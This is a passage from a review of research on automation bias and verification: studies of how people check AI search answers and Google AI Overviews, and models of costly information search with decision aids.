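The drawback is that recruiters must look at every applicant before they get any help. Malin and colleagues cite an average of 250 applications for international companies. At the 20 seconds per application that Dell'Acqua's unaided recruiters took, a first look at all 250 would take almost an hour and a half. A company that bought the software to avoid that work might not accept the delay. It could instead ask recruiters to judge a random sample of applications before they see the ranking, so that they have at least some independent judgments to compare with the algorithm's.

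## People who get an AI answer instead of a list of web pages

With a traditional search engine, a person types a query, picks some of the results, reads them, notices whether they agree, and decides when to stop. An AI system that answers from the web takes over most of these steps and gives the person a conclusion. Someone who doubts the conclusion can open the web pages it cites, often with one click, just as a recruiter who doubts a ranking can open the applications behind it.

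People usually open a page from a list of links to find an answer, but when an AI has already given them one, they open pages to verify it or learn more. This step is easier to skip because the question already seems settled.

People also lose some clues about reliability. A page of results shows who published each item and whether different publishers agree, while an AI answer may hide both. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that four popular chatbots differ greatly in when they search the web. The search engines they use return few results and favour particular websites, and the chatbots may use information from a page without crediting it. So someone who opens every cited page may still not see all the evidence behind an answer.

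### Choosing between two cars

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of search in a randomized experiment. The 90 participants imagined running a delivery service that needed cars with plenty of cargo space but a short body. In each of five tasks, they had to choose which of two SUVs had the higher ratio of cargo space to length. Some used a search engine that returned links, while others used an AI tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in text and cited no sources.

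Everyone did the same last task, which included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The AI tool tended to report this car's cargo space with the seats up, but the task required the space with the seats folded down.

| Average | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Complexity of queries (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Correct choices, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
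| Correct choices, last task | 93% | 47% |

The complexity score is the number of cars, measurements and calculations in a query. People with the AI tool often typed the whole question, while people with the search engine looked up smaller pieces of it.

In the last task, 30 of the 51 people with the AI tool made a single query, and 23 of them received a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. The same happened to four of the ten who made two queries. All 11 who made four or more queries chose correctly, but the tool never gave them a wrong answer to catch. They had apparently asked for the measurements in smaller pieces, which the tool handled better. All 51 people chose in line with what the tool told them, and none of the 27 who received a wrong answer asked about the car again. The number of queries therefore predicted accuracy in this task but did not measure how carefully people checked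 the answers.

These participants had little opportunity to verify anything, because the tool had no links and the researchers expected people to use only the tool they were given. They also had no financial incentive, since a correct choice earned no extra money. But they gave no sign of wanting to check, either. They rated the reliability of their results as highly as the search engine users did, and they enjoyed the task much more (4.41 versus 3.10 out of 5).

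The researchers ran the experiment in 2023, and AI search tools now usually look up current pages and cite them. The results are therefore better evidence of what people do with a wrong answer than of how often they get one. The published statistics also imply that the analysis included only about 29 people who used the search engine. If others dropped out because the task was tedious, those who remained may have been unusually careful.

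If one question in ten is like the last task, then at the rates in the table, people with the AI tool would make about one extra mistake over 50 questions and save about an hour and a half. The time saved is worth the extra mistake when the stakes are low, as in settling a bet, but not when they are high, as in buying a fleet of cars.

### Colouring the doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a visible warning would make people check. All 120 participants used an AI tool, this time for three tasks. For one group, the tool displayed plain text. For another, it coloured a number red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. For a third, it also coloured the more probable numbers green.

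The tool was likely to make a mistake in its first answer to the third task. On that task, 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Of the 31 people who saw coloured numbers and began the third task by asking the whole question, 15 made a meaningful follow-up query. In the second task, where the answer was right, five of 24 did. Of the 19 people who saw plain text and began this way, only two followed up in either task. The colours therefore increased checking most where it was needed, but about half of the people who saw them still didn't check.

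The experiment's design made the colours unusually likely to help. The researchers chose a task in which the model tended to assign low probabilities to its mistakes, so the red usually marked the wrong number. They also gave the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third task, so asking again was enough to get the right answer. In ordinary use, a model can assign a high probability to a wrong number and repeat the mistake when someone asks again.

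Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested confidence displays under less favourable conditions. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions using prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. They could open the links in each answer or search Google in a panel beside it, and the researchers logged both. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words. The researchers did not limit the answers to those with accurate scores.

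No display improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often (73% of the time, compared with 67% without it). The diagram did not increase agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without confidence information, and searched the web for 25% compared with 34%. (One margin of error in the researchers' table extends above 100%, so the click figures may be average numbers of clicks and not shares of questions.)

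People may have treated the diagram as a check on the answer, although the same model had written the answer and the scores. Doctors face the same problem when an AI system explains its own recommendation. However, people with the diagram searched the web more when the answer was wrong than when it was right, while people without confidence information showed no such difference. Accuracy may not have fallen because people with the diagram checked less overall but more often when the answer was wrong.

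### Clicks on ordinary Google searches

Google now places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, on many of its results pages. In July 2025 the marketing news site PPC Land reported that AI Overviews reached 1.5 billion users a month. This has given researchers a chance to study people's own searches.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different searches, 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

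Pew did not control who saw a summary, and longer searches were more likely to produce one. Google summarized 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two. Someone who types a shop's name probably wants to visit its website, while someone who types a full question may only want a fact. Pew also reran the searches in April to find out which ones produced summaries, so some people may have seen a different page in March. According to PPC Land, Google said the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

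Random assignment avoids the problem of comparing different searches. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI summary and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 used Google as usual. Over 95% of people in these two groups either noticed no change to Google or were unsure whether they had. Google produced a summary, or would have produced one, for about 42% of searches.

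| | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that trigger a summary: clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches that trigger a summary: share with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Other searches: clicks to other websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other searches: share with no such click | 50% | 47% |

The summaries reduced clicks by 38%, which came to about seven or eight fewer page visits per person over the two weeks. The abstract of *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a revised version of the analysis and gives the figure as 39.8%.

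When summaries were hidden in the experiment, people clicked almost as often in searches that would have triggered one (0.61) as in other searches (0.66). The kind of search therefore made little difference to clicking in this sample, so the summaries probably caused much of the gap that Pew found.

Hiding the summary raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search when it was at the top of the page, as it was in more than 80% of cases, but made no difference when it was lower down. Agarwal and Sen caution that Google chose the position, so the searches with the summary lower down may have been of a different kind.

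An extension redirected all searches by a third group of 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. They made 0.36 clicks to other websites per search, compared with 0.52 for people who used Google as usual, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. Many people removed the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed probably liked conversational search more than average. Even they rated their satisfaction with Google at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.0 in the other two groups.

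### Satisfied needs and skipped checks

Click records don't show whether a person who opened no pages had already found what they needed or skipped a check they should have made. For example, someone who asks which time zone Denver is in has no need to open a page, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together may have a serious need to.

Clicks are also an ambiguous sign of checking. People who saw no summary mostly clicked to find an answer, and a person who believes the first web page they open is not checking any more than a person who believes a summary. A careful person can also compare a summary with the short extracts below it without clicking. The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 clicks therefore shows that people visited websites less, but it is unknown how much of the drop reflects less checking.

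The survey at the end of the experiment fits the idea that people's needs were satisfied. People with and without summaries gave almost identical ratings to the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. But the car experiment showed that people can also be satisfied after accepting a wrong answer. Neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen recorded whether people ended up with correct information.

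In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that people who clicked spent about as long on the websites whether or not they had seen summaries. The summaries apparently replaced some longer reading as well as quick visits to look up one fact. If they had replaced mainly quick visits, the remaining visits should have been longer on average.

Clicks on the sources cited in a summary are the clicks most likely to be checks of that summary. Pew's figure for these clicks is only 1%, which suggests that people seldom check a summary against its own sources, although some may go to an ordinary search result or another website instead.

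### When one kind of information becomes easier to find

A summary can mislead people even if everything in it is true, because it makes some facts much easier to find than others. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Do Reductions in Search Costs for Partial Information on Online Platforms*, studied a simpler case of this problem. In August 2015 the review site Yelp began using AI to sort the photos in its restaurant reviews into categories. This made the photos easier to find, but not the written reviews, where people describe the service.

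The researchers matched restaurants on Yelp with restaurants on TripAdvisor, which did not introduce the feature, and compared how each site changed over time. Anything that affected restaurants in general should have affected both sites, so a change on Yelp alone suggests that the feature caused it. They found that Yelp users made worse restaurant choices after the feature was introduced. An analysis of customers' complaints suggested that this was mainly because users had become less aware of how good the service was.

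Jiang and colleagues conclude that people paid more attention to the information that had become easier to get and less to the rest. The students in the prescribing experiment did something similar when they opened the handbook page for a flagged medicine and neglected the page for a medicine without an alert. However, the evidence of neglect in the Yelp study came from people's complaints, not from records of what they read. Attractive photos may also have raised expectations, so that ordinary service disappointed more people even if they read as many reviews as before.

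### Who asks the AI and who checks it

In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) examined whether people's general approach to decisions predicts how they use an AI. They asked 810 online volunteers to classify ten statements about food, such as "Pregnant women should be eating for two", as facts or myths. For each statement, participants could reveal ChatGPT's verdict and then its explanation. The researchers arranged for six of the ten verdicts to be right.

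Beforehand, participants had answered most of a questionnaire about how they make decisions. It measured vigilance, the habit of gathering information thoroughly before deciding, and "buckpassing", the tendency to leave decisions to others. (It also measured hurried, anxious decision-making, which made no significant difference.)

On average, participants revealed the verdict for 30% of the statements. The strongest buckpassers did so for 33% and the weakest for 25%. Participants spent 0.4 seconds less reading an explanation for each extra point on the 12-point buckpassing scale, and 0.5 seconds more for each extra point of vigilance. These differences are small compared with the average reading time of 14 seconds. The questionnaire scores explained less than 1% of the variation in who revealed the verdicts, and the link with buckpassing was no longer clearly significant once Mei and colleagues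 accounted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI (p = 0.06).

People can also look at an explanation for longer without verifying it. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and for some of the wrong verdicts the researchers had asked it for arguments that people would use to support the false claim. A vigilant person who read one of these arguments closely had no outside source within the task to compare it with.

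When the AI's verdict was wrong, participants who revealed it classified 23% of the statements correctly, compared with 57% for those who did not. When it was right, the figures were 90% and 84%. People probably revealed verdicts mostly when they were unsure, so these differences don't measure the effect of the advice exactly, but they do show how much accuracy depends on the AI's error rate. With four wrong verdicts in ten, overall accuracy is 63% for participants who revealed the verdict and 73% for those who did not. ChatGPT itself had been wrong on only three of the 30 statements the researchers tried. With that error rate and the same behaviour, the figures would be 83% and 81%.

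In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers against outside sources. The 199 participants answered six factual questions, each with the chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot was right half the time. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Some people checked every answer, and others never checked. Their existing opinion of chatbots was a better predictor of checking than anything about the answer itself. If that is typical, an average rate of checking can be misleading, because 50% could mean that everyone checks half of the answers, or that half of the people check all of them and the rest check none. Better warnings on doubtful answers could help in the first case, but might do little for people who never consider checking.

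People also agreed more with the chatbot's wrong answers when it wrote in a warm style than when it wrote in a neutral one, although both versions gave the same answers.

People who consulted a second AI system were more accurate, but people who searched the web were not. Participants chose their own sources, so those who used a second AI may already have been better at such questions. Yazan and colleagues also cite experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching the web for information about false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true.

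### Advice on request and advice by default

People choose to ask a chatbot, but Google's summaries appear without a request. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) tested whether this difference matters in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). BIT gave 3,793 British and American adults scenarios in which people tend to reason badly. One group had no AI, and a second could ask an AI for advice. In its summary, BIT says a third group saw advice by default, but according to the methods section, this group had to send the AI a message before they could answer. The trial therefore compares optional advice with compulsory advice.

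In one scenario, participants had booked a non-refundable hotel room for a meeting and then learned that a better room was available for free. Without AI, participants were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel room if they had paid £300 than if they had paid £30. With compulsory AI advice, the gap was 16 points.

In another scenario, participants imagined they were taxi drivers and chose between two routes after a trip on the more reliable one. A single late arrival raised the share who switched to the worse route by 32 percentage points without AI and by 10 with compulsory AI advice. Participants also guessed how many babies are born in the US each day after seeing a number they knew was random. Seeing 50,000 instead of 100 raised the typical guess by about 24,000 without AI and by about 2,000 with compulsory advice.

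Compulsory AI advice made people more susceptible to the decoy effect. When BIT added a pointless expensive option to a choice of magazine subscriptions, the share of people who chose the cheapest subscription fell by about 10 percentage points without AI and about 30 with it. The AI sometimes explained that the extra option was a trick to sell the most expensive subscription, but still recommended that subscription.

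Optional advice generally had weaker effects, both helpful and harmful. It clearly reduced the influence of the random number but did not significantly change the choice of room or route. The most likely reason is that some people never asked for the advice.

These results are less reliable than the large sample suggests. In the group without AI, 94% finished the survey, compared with 70% in the group with compulsory advice, which took longer. BIT calculated that in the worst case this difference could shrink or reverse many of the effects. The trial also gives little information about checking, since most scenarios required better reasoning about facts already on the screen. When participants later faced two similar scenarios without the AI, those who had used it did no better or worse than the others.

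### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who realize they don't know something have a reason to look further. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether an available AI answer removes that reason. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

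In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. When no money was at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The AI must therefore have stopped some people from answering correctly. Only one experiment measured confidence, which averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it when no money was at stake.

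Financial incentives made people somewhat more careful. In the third of these designs, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten for each wrong one, and saw a reminder of this with every question. They asked the AI less often than people without these incentives (4.5 questions out of six compared with 5.3), declined to answer more often (8% compared with 2%) and were right more often (16% compared with 11%). People with the same incentives but no AI declined far more often, at 41%.

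The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically. People declined to answer 1% of questions without payments and 7% with them, almost the same as when they had to ask for the AI's answer. Showing it to everyone changed little because people who had to ask did so for nearly nine in ten of the film questions. How much a default matters probably depends on how many people would have asked anyway, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with BIT's.

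The drop in "I don't know" answers was reasonable given what participants believed. With the ten-cent payments, it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and people with AI put their confidence at about 74 out of 100. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop can't be sensible reliance because the advice was wrong, but participants did not know it was wrong. The participants' mistake was to trust the advice so much, and they had little evidence against it.

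That mistake cost people money in the experiment that measured confidence. Participants who could win or lose money lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions with AI, compared with 8 cents without it.

The researchers did not record whether people looked anywhere else, so the experiments show that people admitted ignorance less often but not whether they checked less. The situation was also unusual, because several leading models answered most of the same questions correctly when the researchers tried them. With a model like that, fewer people might say "I don't know" simply because more of them know the answer. Nobody has yet tested whether people decline to answer as rarely when the AI is usually right.

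### Searching longer with an AI

An AI system doesn't always shorten a search. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for a live event they would like to attend. Some used only ordinary filters, some used only a chatbot, and some had both. People with only the chatbot searched for longest, because some kept asking for suggestions. They were also less satisfied with both the search and the event they chose. The researchers used a method that rewards honest answers to ask how much people would pay for their chosen event. The average was $24.97 with only the chatbot, $27.93 with only filters, and $30.44 with both.

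The results probably differ from those of the car experiment because the questions were of a different kind. A ratio of cargo space to length has one right answer, so the search can end when the AI supplies it. A chatbot can't determine which concert someone would enjoy, and people may keep asking until something appeals to them. People who search longer for this reason are exploring options rather than checking an answer, since a suggested concert can't be wrong in the way a ratio can.

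Other experiments found that people did check AI answers when checking was easy. In the study of medical questions, many participants, including some who saw no confidence display, said they checked because they knew that AI makes mistakes. Some described the answer as a starting point for their own research. The researchers placed the links and the search panel next to the answer, which may have encouraged checking. Even so, participants without a confidence display accepted about half of the wrong answers, so being willing to check was often not enough to find the mistake.

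Some people check more than they need to. In the study of chatbot users, some participants who verified every answer wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which people had to find the best of several options. Those who used ChatGPT visited fewer websites than those who used Google and did no worse. In that task, the extra visits apparently took time without improving the result.

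An AI can also ask questions instead of giving answers, or suggest what evidence to look at next. BIT gave a fourth group an AI instructed to help people reflect without telling them what to choose. This AI did not significantly reduce the influence of the sunk hotel payment, the late taxi or the random number. Only 65% of the people in this group finished the survey, the lowest share of any group, so people may be more likely to quit when an AI makes them do more of the thinking.

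## Models and laboratory games in which looking has a cost

Mathematical models and laboratory games make it easier to determine when someone should stop looking for information, because the researcher assumes or sets a cost for looking and can then calculate how much looking is worth that cost. In everyday use, nobody can say exactly when someone choosing a concert should have stopped asking a chatbot for suggestions.

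### A price for each unit of information

Economists who study rational inattention, an approach Christopher Sims set out in 2003, assume that information is available to everyone but takes effort to absorb. A person with limited attention therefore has to choose how much to learn as well as what to decide. The approach measures learning by the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Someone who considers two answers equally likely has an entropy of one bit, which falls to zero if they become certain. The formulas use a larger unit, the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

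Suppose a person must choose between two options. The right choice earns 1, the wrong choice earns nothing, and each nat of information costs c. The person gathers no information once the probability they assign to either option being right exceeds e^(1/c) / (1 + e^(1/c)). If c is 0.5, this limit is about 88%.

| Belief in A before looking | Information bought | Chance of being right without looking | Chance of being right after any looking | Expected payoff after costs |
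|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 bits | 50% | 88% | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.19 bits | 80% | 88% | 0.81 |
| 90% | none | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |

The person who starts at 20% already thinks B is probably right, so they gain very little from looking. Looking raises their chance of being right by eight percentage points, but the effort offsets most of that benefit. Anyone who looks continues until they are 88% sure, wherever they started.

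This person gathers 0.47 bits of information when their belief in A is 50%. At 90% they choose without looking, so an aid that raises their belief from 50% to 90% prevents the search. An aid that raises it from 10% to 50% causes a search, because at 10% they would have chosen B without looking.

### A machine that settles part of the question

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, use a more complex model than this example to examine how a machine's help affects errors and effort. Their machine assesses part of the evidence with perfect accuracy. In a medical version, a patient has a disease only if two signs are both present, and the machine checks for one of them. If that sign is absent, the doctor knows the patient is healthy. If it is present, the disease becomes more likely, but the doctor still has to judge the rest of the case. Reading the machine's result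 takes no effort. The doctor can learn any amount of other information about the patient, with effort proportional to how much it reduces the doctor's uncertainty, measured as entropy.

Boyacı and colleagues prove that this machine never makes the doctor less accurate overall and never increases the number of sick patients the doctor misses. But it can lead the doctor to diagnose more healthy people as sick and to work harder.

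Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, and half of those with a positive result from the machine have it. The machine must then give a positive result for 20% of patients. If c is 0.5, the formulas give these results for 1,000 patients.

| | Doctor alone | Doctor with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctor looks into further | 0 | 200 |
| Sick patients missed | 100 | 12 |
| Healthy patients diagnosed as sick | 0 | 12 |

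Without the machine, the doctor declares everyone healthy, because a 10% chance of disease is too low to justify investigating. A real doctor would probably investigate, since missing a disease is usually worse than a false alarm. Boyacı and colleagues also analyze cases where the two errors are not equally bad, and find the same kinds of effect.

ESMT Berlin's *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human’s workload, too* (2023), a press release from the business school where two of the researchers work, warns of "more misdiagnosed patients" when a disease is rare and time is short. In the model, misdiagnoses increase only among healthy patients, and the total number of errors in the example falls from 100 to 24.

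The machine is most likely to increase effort when attention is scarce, for example when people are under time pressure or doing several tasks at once. In the next example, 20% of patients have the disease, and a positive result again raises the chance to 50%. A higher c represents a busier doctor.

| Cost of information (c) | Average information taken in without the machine | Average with the machine |
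|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.33 bits | 0.25 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 0.6 | 0.09 bits | 0.15 bits |

The doctor with plenty of time would have examined most cases closely anyway, so the machine saves work by clearing 60% of the patients. The busy doctor would have treated a 20% chance as almost settled, but the machine makes the answer uncertain for the other 40% of patients, which gives the doctor more to check. A hospital that installs an aid to relieve overworked staff could therefore increase their workload. The busy doctor still takes in less information per patient than the doctor with time, and effort falls when the machine mostly confirms what the doctor already expected.

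### Less looking and the same number of errors

Boyacı and colleagues extend the model to cover the mistakes that real aids make. If both answers start out equally likely, c is 0.5, and the person knows how accurate the aid is, the extended model gives these figures.

| | No aid | Aid that is right 70% of the time | Aid that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information taken in | 0.47 bits | 0.35 bits | none |
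| Correct decisions overall | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| Correct decisions when the aid is right | – | 96% | 100% |
| Correct decisions when the aid is wrong | – | 70% | 0% |

With the weaker aid, the person looks at a quarter less information and makes exactly as many errors as without an aid. They still look until they are 88% sure, but the aid's advice starts them closer to that level. The errors fall on different cases, though. The person gets 30% of cases wrong when the aid is wrong, compared with 12% without an aid, and fewer than 12% wrong when the aid is right.

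The person with the better aid never checks it and follows every mistake it makes. An experimenter who tested only the aid's mistakes would report severe automation bias, even though this person makes slightly better decisions than before with no effort. Studies that plant wrong advice therefore also need to report accuracy when the advice is right.

All this assumes that people know how good the aid is. Someone who mistook the 70% aid for the 90% one would stop looking, and would be right 70% of the time instead of 88%. Boyacı and colleagues consider people who trust the machine too little, but not people who trust it too much. Too much trust probably explains some of the worst results in the experiments, such as the film questions that people answered confidently with an AI that was nearly always wrong.

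### Information in fixed amounts

The proof that accurate help never reduces accuracy also requires that people can buy any amount of information. Boyacı and colleagues show that without this assumption, accurate help can reduce accuracy. Suppose a doctor can only order tests that are right 70% of the time and cost 0.1 each. If the patient has a 50% chance of having the disease, one test is worth buying, and the doctor is right 70% of the time.

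Now a free and accurate machine examines the patient first. Five times out of six, its result raises the chance of disease to 60%, and a test is no longer worth its price. The doctor then diagnoses the disease without testing and is right 60% of the time. The other sixth of the time, the machine rules the disease out. The doctor's overall accuracy is 66.7%, so the machine's accurate information has made the doctor's decisions worse than they were without it.

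Boyacı and colleagues find this prediction implausible and cite that as a reason to prefer rational inattention. But the doctor in the example is acting reasonably, because accuracy minus the cost of the test is 0.6 without the machine and 0.667 with it. The patient might object, since a wrong diagnosis harms the patient while the doctor bears the cost of checking.

Many real checks come in fixed amounts. A prescriber either opens a page of the drug handbook or doesn't, and an operator can't open part of a tank reading. Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters also has a check with a fixed cost, and in his model too a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions. But people can skim a page, so the assumption that they can take in any amount of information has some basis too. Which assumption fits better probably depends on the task.

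Reading the aid's output also takes effort, but Boyacı and colleagues treat it as effortless. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a more informative prediction takes more attention to use. A cruder output can then lead to better results, because people spend less effort interpreting it. In the later paper *Beyond the Black Box*, Boyacı and colleagues add explanations, which they model as clues to whether the machine's prediction is reliable.

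Some aids offer a short list of possible answers rather than a single answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) applies rational inattention to people who use such a list to decide which answers to consider. It mentions an image-labelling experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which some participants said they read the list before looking carefully at the image. Reading the list first would save them effort when it contained the right answer, but they might never think of an answer it left out.

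### Aircraft conflicts and the pull of advice

Air traffic controllers use software that warns them when two aircraft may come too close. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) asked whether people treat such a warning as one more input or let it make the decision for them. Participants judged whether aircraft were in conflict, which in another experiment with this kind of task, *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty*, meant that two aircraft would pass within five nautical miles of each other. Strickland and colleagues compared decisions made without an aid and with aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time.

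They analysed the results with an evidence accumulation model. Such models assume that people collect evidence for each possible answer over time and respond when the total for one answer reaches a threshold. Researchers can estimate how fast evidence builds up for each answer by fitting the model to both choices and response times.

In an invented example, a participant gives an answer once the evidence for it reaches ten units. The display provides two units a second for "conflict", the correct answer, and one unit a second for "no conflict". Without an aid, the participant answers correctly after five seconds. Suppose an aid wrongly advises "no conflict". If the participant treats the aid as an adviser, they might discount some of what they see, so that "conflict" gains only one and a half units a second. They would still answer correctly, but after 6.7 seconds. If the advice instead counts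 as evidence and adds two units a second to "no conflict", they would give that wrong answer after 3.3 seconds.

As in other studies, participants were more accurate than unaided people when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. When they answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than they did on matching decisions without an aid. The 75% aid affected choices and response times less than the 95% aid did, and participants trusted it less.

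According to the fitted model, participants mostly used the 75% aid as an adviser, but they accumulated evidence directly from the 95% aid's advice. The cost account roughly predicts this. If c is 0.5, someone with no other information should keep looking after advice from the 75% aid, which is below the 88% limit, and stop after advice from the 95% aid.

The match is imperfect, because a person who followed the cost account exactly would ignore the display whenever they had the better aid, whereas under direct accumulation they would add the advice to whatever they saw. Strickland and colleagues also used people's choices and response times to infer what they did with the evidence, so the slow correct answers may come from people who looked at the aircraft again or from people who looked once and took longer to overcome the advice. Eye tracking could help distinguish the two.

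Participants who trusted the aid more also accumulated more evidence directly from its advice. Strickland and colleagues suggest that trust affects decisions in this way. But the correlation would also appear if people came to trust the aid because they had relied on its advice and found it usually right.

### Advice about what to look at next

All these aids give information about the answer. An aid can instead recommend what to examine next without suggesting an answer, like the card that directed readers to one part of a chest X-ray. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) traces this idea to a 1986 paper by Moore and Whinston on systems that recommend which source to consult next and when to stop.

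In models where looking has a cost, advice about the answer reduces looking by making the person more certain, while advice about where to look changes how much the person learns for a given effort. The second kind of advice could shorten a search by leading the person straight to the decisive evidence, or lengthen it by making a further look worthwhile.

In *How Does AI Moderation Influence Decision-Makers’ Information Search And Accuracy?*, Cremen, Hoffmann and Katsikopoulous tested search advice in a medical game with 85 psychology students. The students saw a symptom, chose up to four tests, and picked one of four diseases. A correct diagnosis earned $1,000 in the game. After a round with feedback, the students diagnosed patients on their own, and the researchers recorded which tests each student preferred. In the last round, an AI sometimes gave advice before the first test. It suggested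 the test the student had chosen most often, the one chosen least often, or a different one.

The researchers measured variety by the chance that two of a student's first tests, picked at random, would differ. A student who always began with the same test would score 0, and one who began equally often with each of four tests would score 0.75. Advice to repeat the usual test reduced both variety and the time students spent searching, while advice to try another test increased both. Accuracy stayed between 55% and 57% throughout, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

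The advice changed how long students searched, even though it contained no information about the patient. Perhaps their usual test was the most informative one for them, so a student who began with a less useful test would need more tests to reach the same confidence. That would explain both the longer searches and the unchanged accuracy. The students may also have taken advice to repeat a test as a sign that it was enough, and advice to vary their tests as a sign that they should be thorough. Cremen and colleagues mention no charge for tests, so extra ones may have taken only time.

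### Ten boxes and an algorithm

In some games, people can only learn about an option by choosing it. In *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022) gave people ten boxes and 70 choices. Each choice earned a random number of points from the chosen box, and some boxes gave more on average than others. To learn about another box, people therefore had to give up the points they could have earned from the best box they had found so far.

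The analysis covered 587 people. Everyone first played three rounds alone. In the next three, most of them saw a yellow square around the box that an algorithm recommended. The algorithm keeps an estimate of each box's average and of how uncertain that estimate is. To score a box, it multiplies the uncertainty by a number, φ, and adds the result to the estimated average. It recommends the box with the highest score.

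Suppose a person has chosen one box ten times, and the algorithm estimates that the box gives 60 points, with an uncertainty of 3. It has no data on another box, so it uses a default estimate of 50, with an uncertainty of 10. The algorithm scores each box by multiplying the uncertainty by φ and adding the result to the estimate. With φ at 0.4, the familiar box scores 61.2 and the unknown box 54, so the algorithm recommends the familiar box. With φ at 3.3, the scores are 69.9 and 83, so it recommends the unknown box. The researchers chose these two values because algorithms with either one earned about 61 points per choice in simulations. A third version, with φ at 1.4, earned 62.

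| Average in the last three rounds | No advice | φ = 0.4 | φ = 1.4 | φ = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches between boxes per round | 22.3 | 14.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Points per choice | 58.9 | 60.4 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Choices that matched the advice, out of 70 | – | 57 | 54 | 35 |

People with the two more cautious algorithms explored less than people without advice and earned significantly more. Some of the exploration they gave up was probably aimless, since Bao and colleagues cite research that people in these games often switch at random instead of choosing the boxes they know least about. With φ at 3.3, people did not differ significantly from those without advice in how often they switched or how many points they earned.

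The group without advice is needed for these comparisons because people switch less with practice. People who never received advice went from 32 switches per round to 22 in the later rounds. People who received the most cautious advice went from 33 when they played alone to 14.6 with the advice, so practice accounts for about half of their drop.

People followed the most exploratory algorithm only half the time. Bao and colleagues suggest that people take consistent advice as a sign of expertise and distrust an adviser that keeps changing its recommendation. The algorithm's design may also partly explain why people followed it less often than the cautious one. An unexplored box stays uncertain until somebody opens it, so a person who ignored a suggestion to try one would probably get similar suggestions again, and each refusal would count as another mismatch. People may also have matched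 the cautious algorithm often because it recommended the box they were going to choose anyway. Bao and colleagues recognized this second problem and also fitted a model of each person's own tendencies.

People may also resist exploratory advice because following it lowers their expected score at first. Leaving a box that gives 60 points for an unknown one means an expected loss of about ten points now, while the benefit comes later and only if the new box is better. People who care about the next result will find that unattractive, even if following the advice works out about as well over 70 choices.

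### An assistant that made people look at more

Quan and Chin's assistant summarized notes that people had written themselves, then asked what mattered most to them or what they still needed to know. It did not recommend an answer or a piece of evidence. In the main experiment, 54 people each compared two fictional options in three scenarios. Each option had 25 hidden items of information, but participants did not know how many there were. They began each scenario with 120 points, lost three for each item they opened, and gained 50 if they chose the better option.

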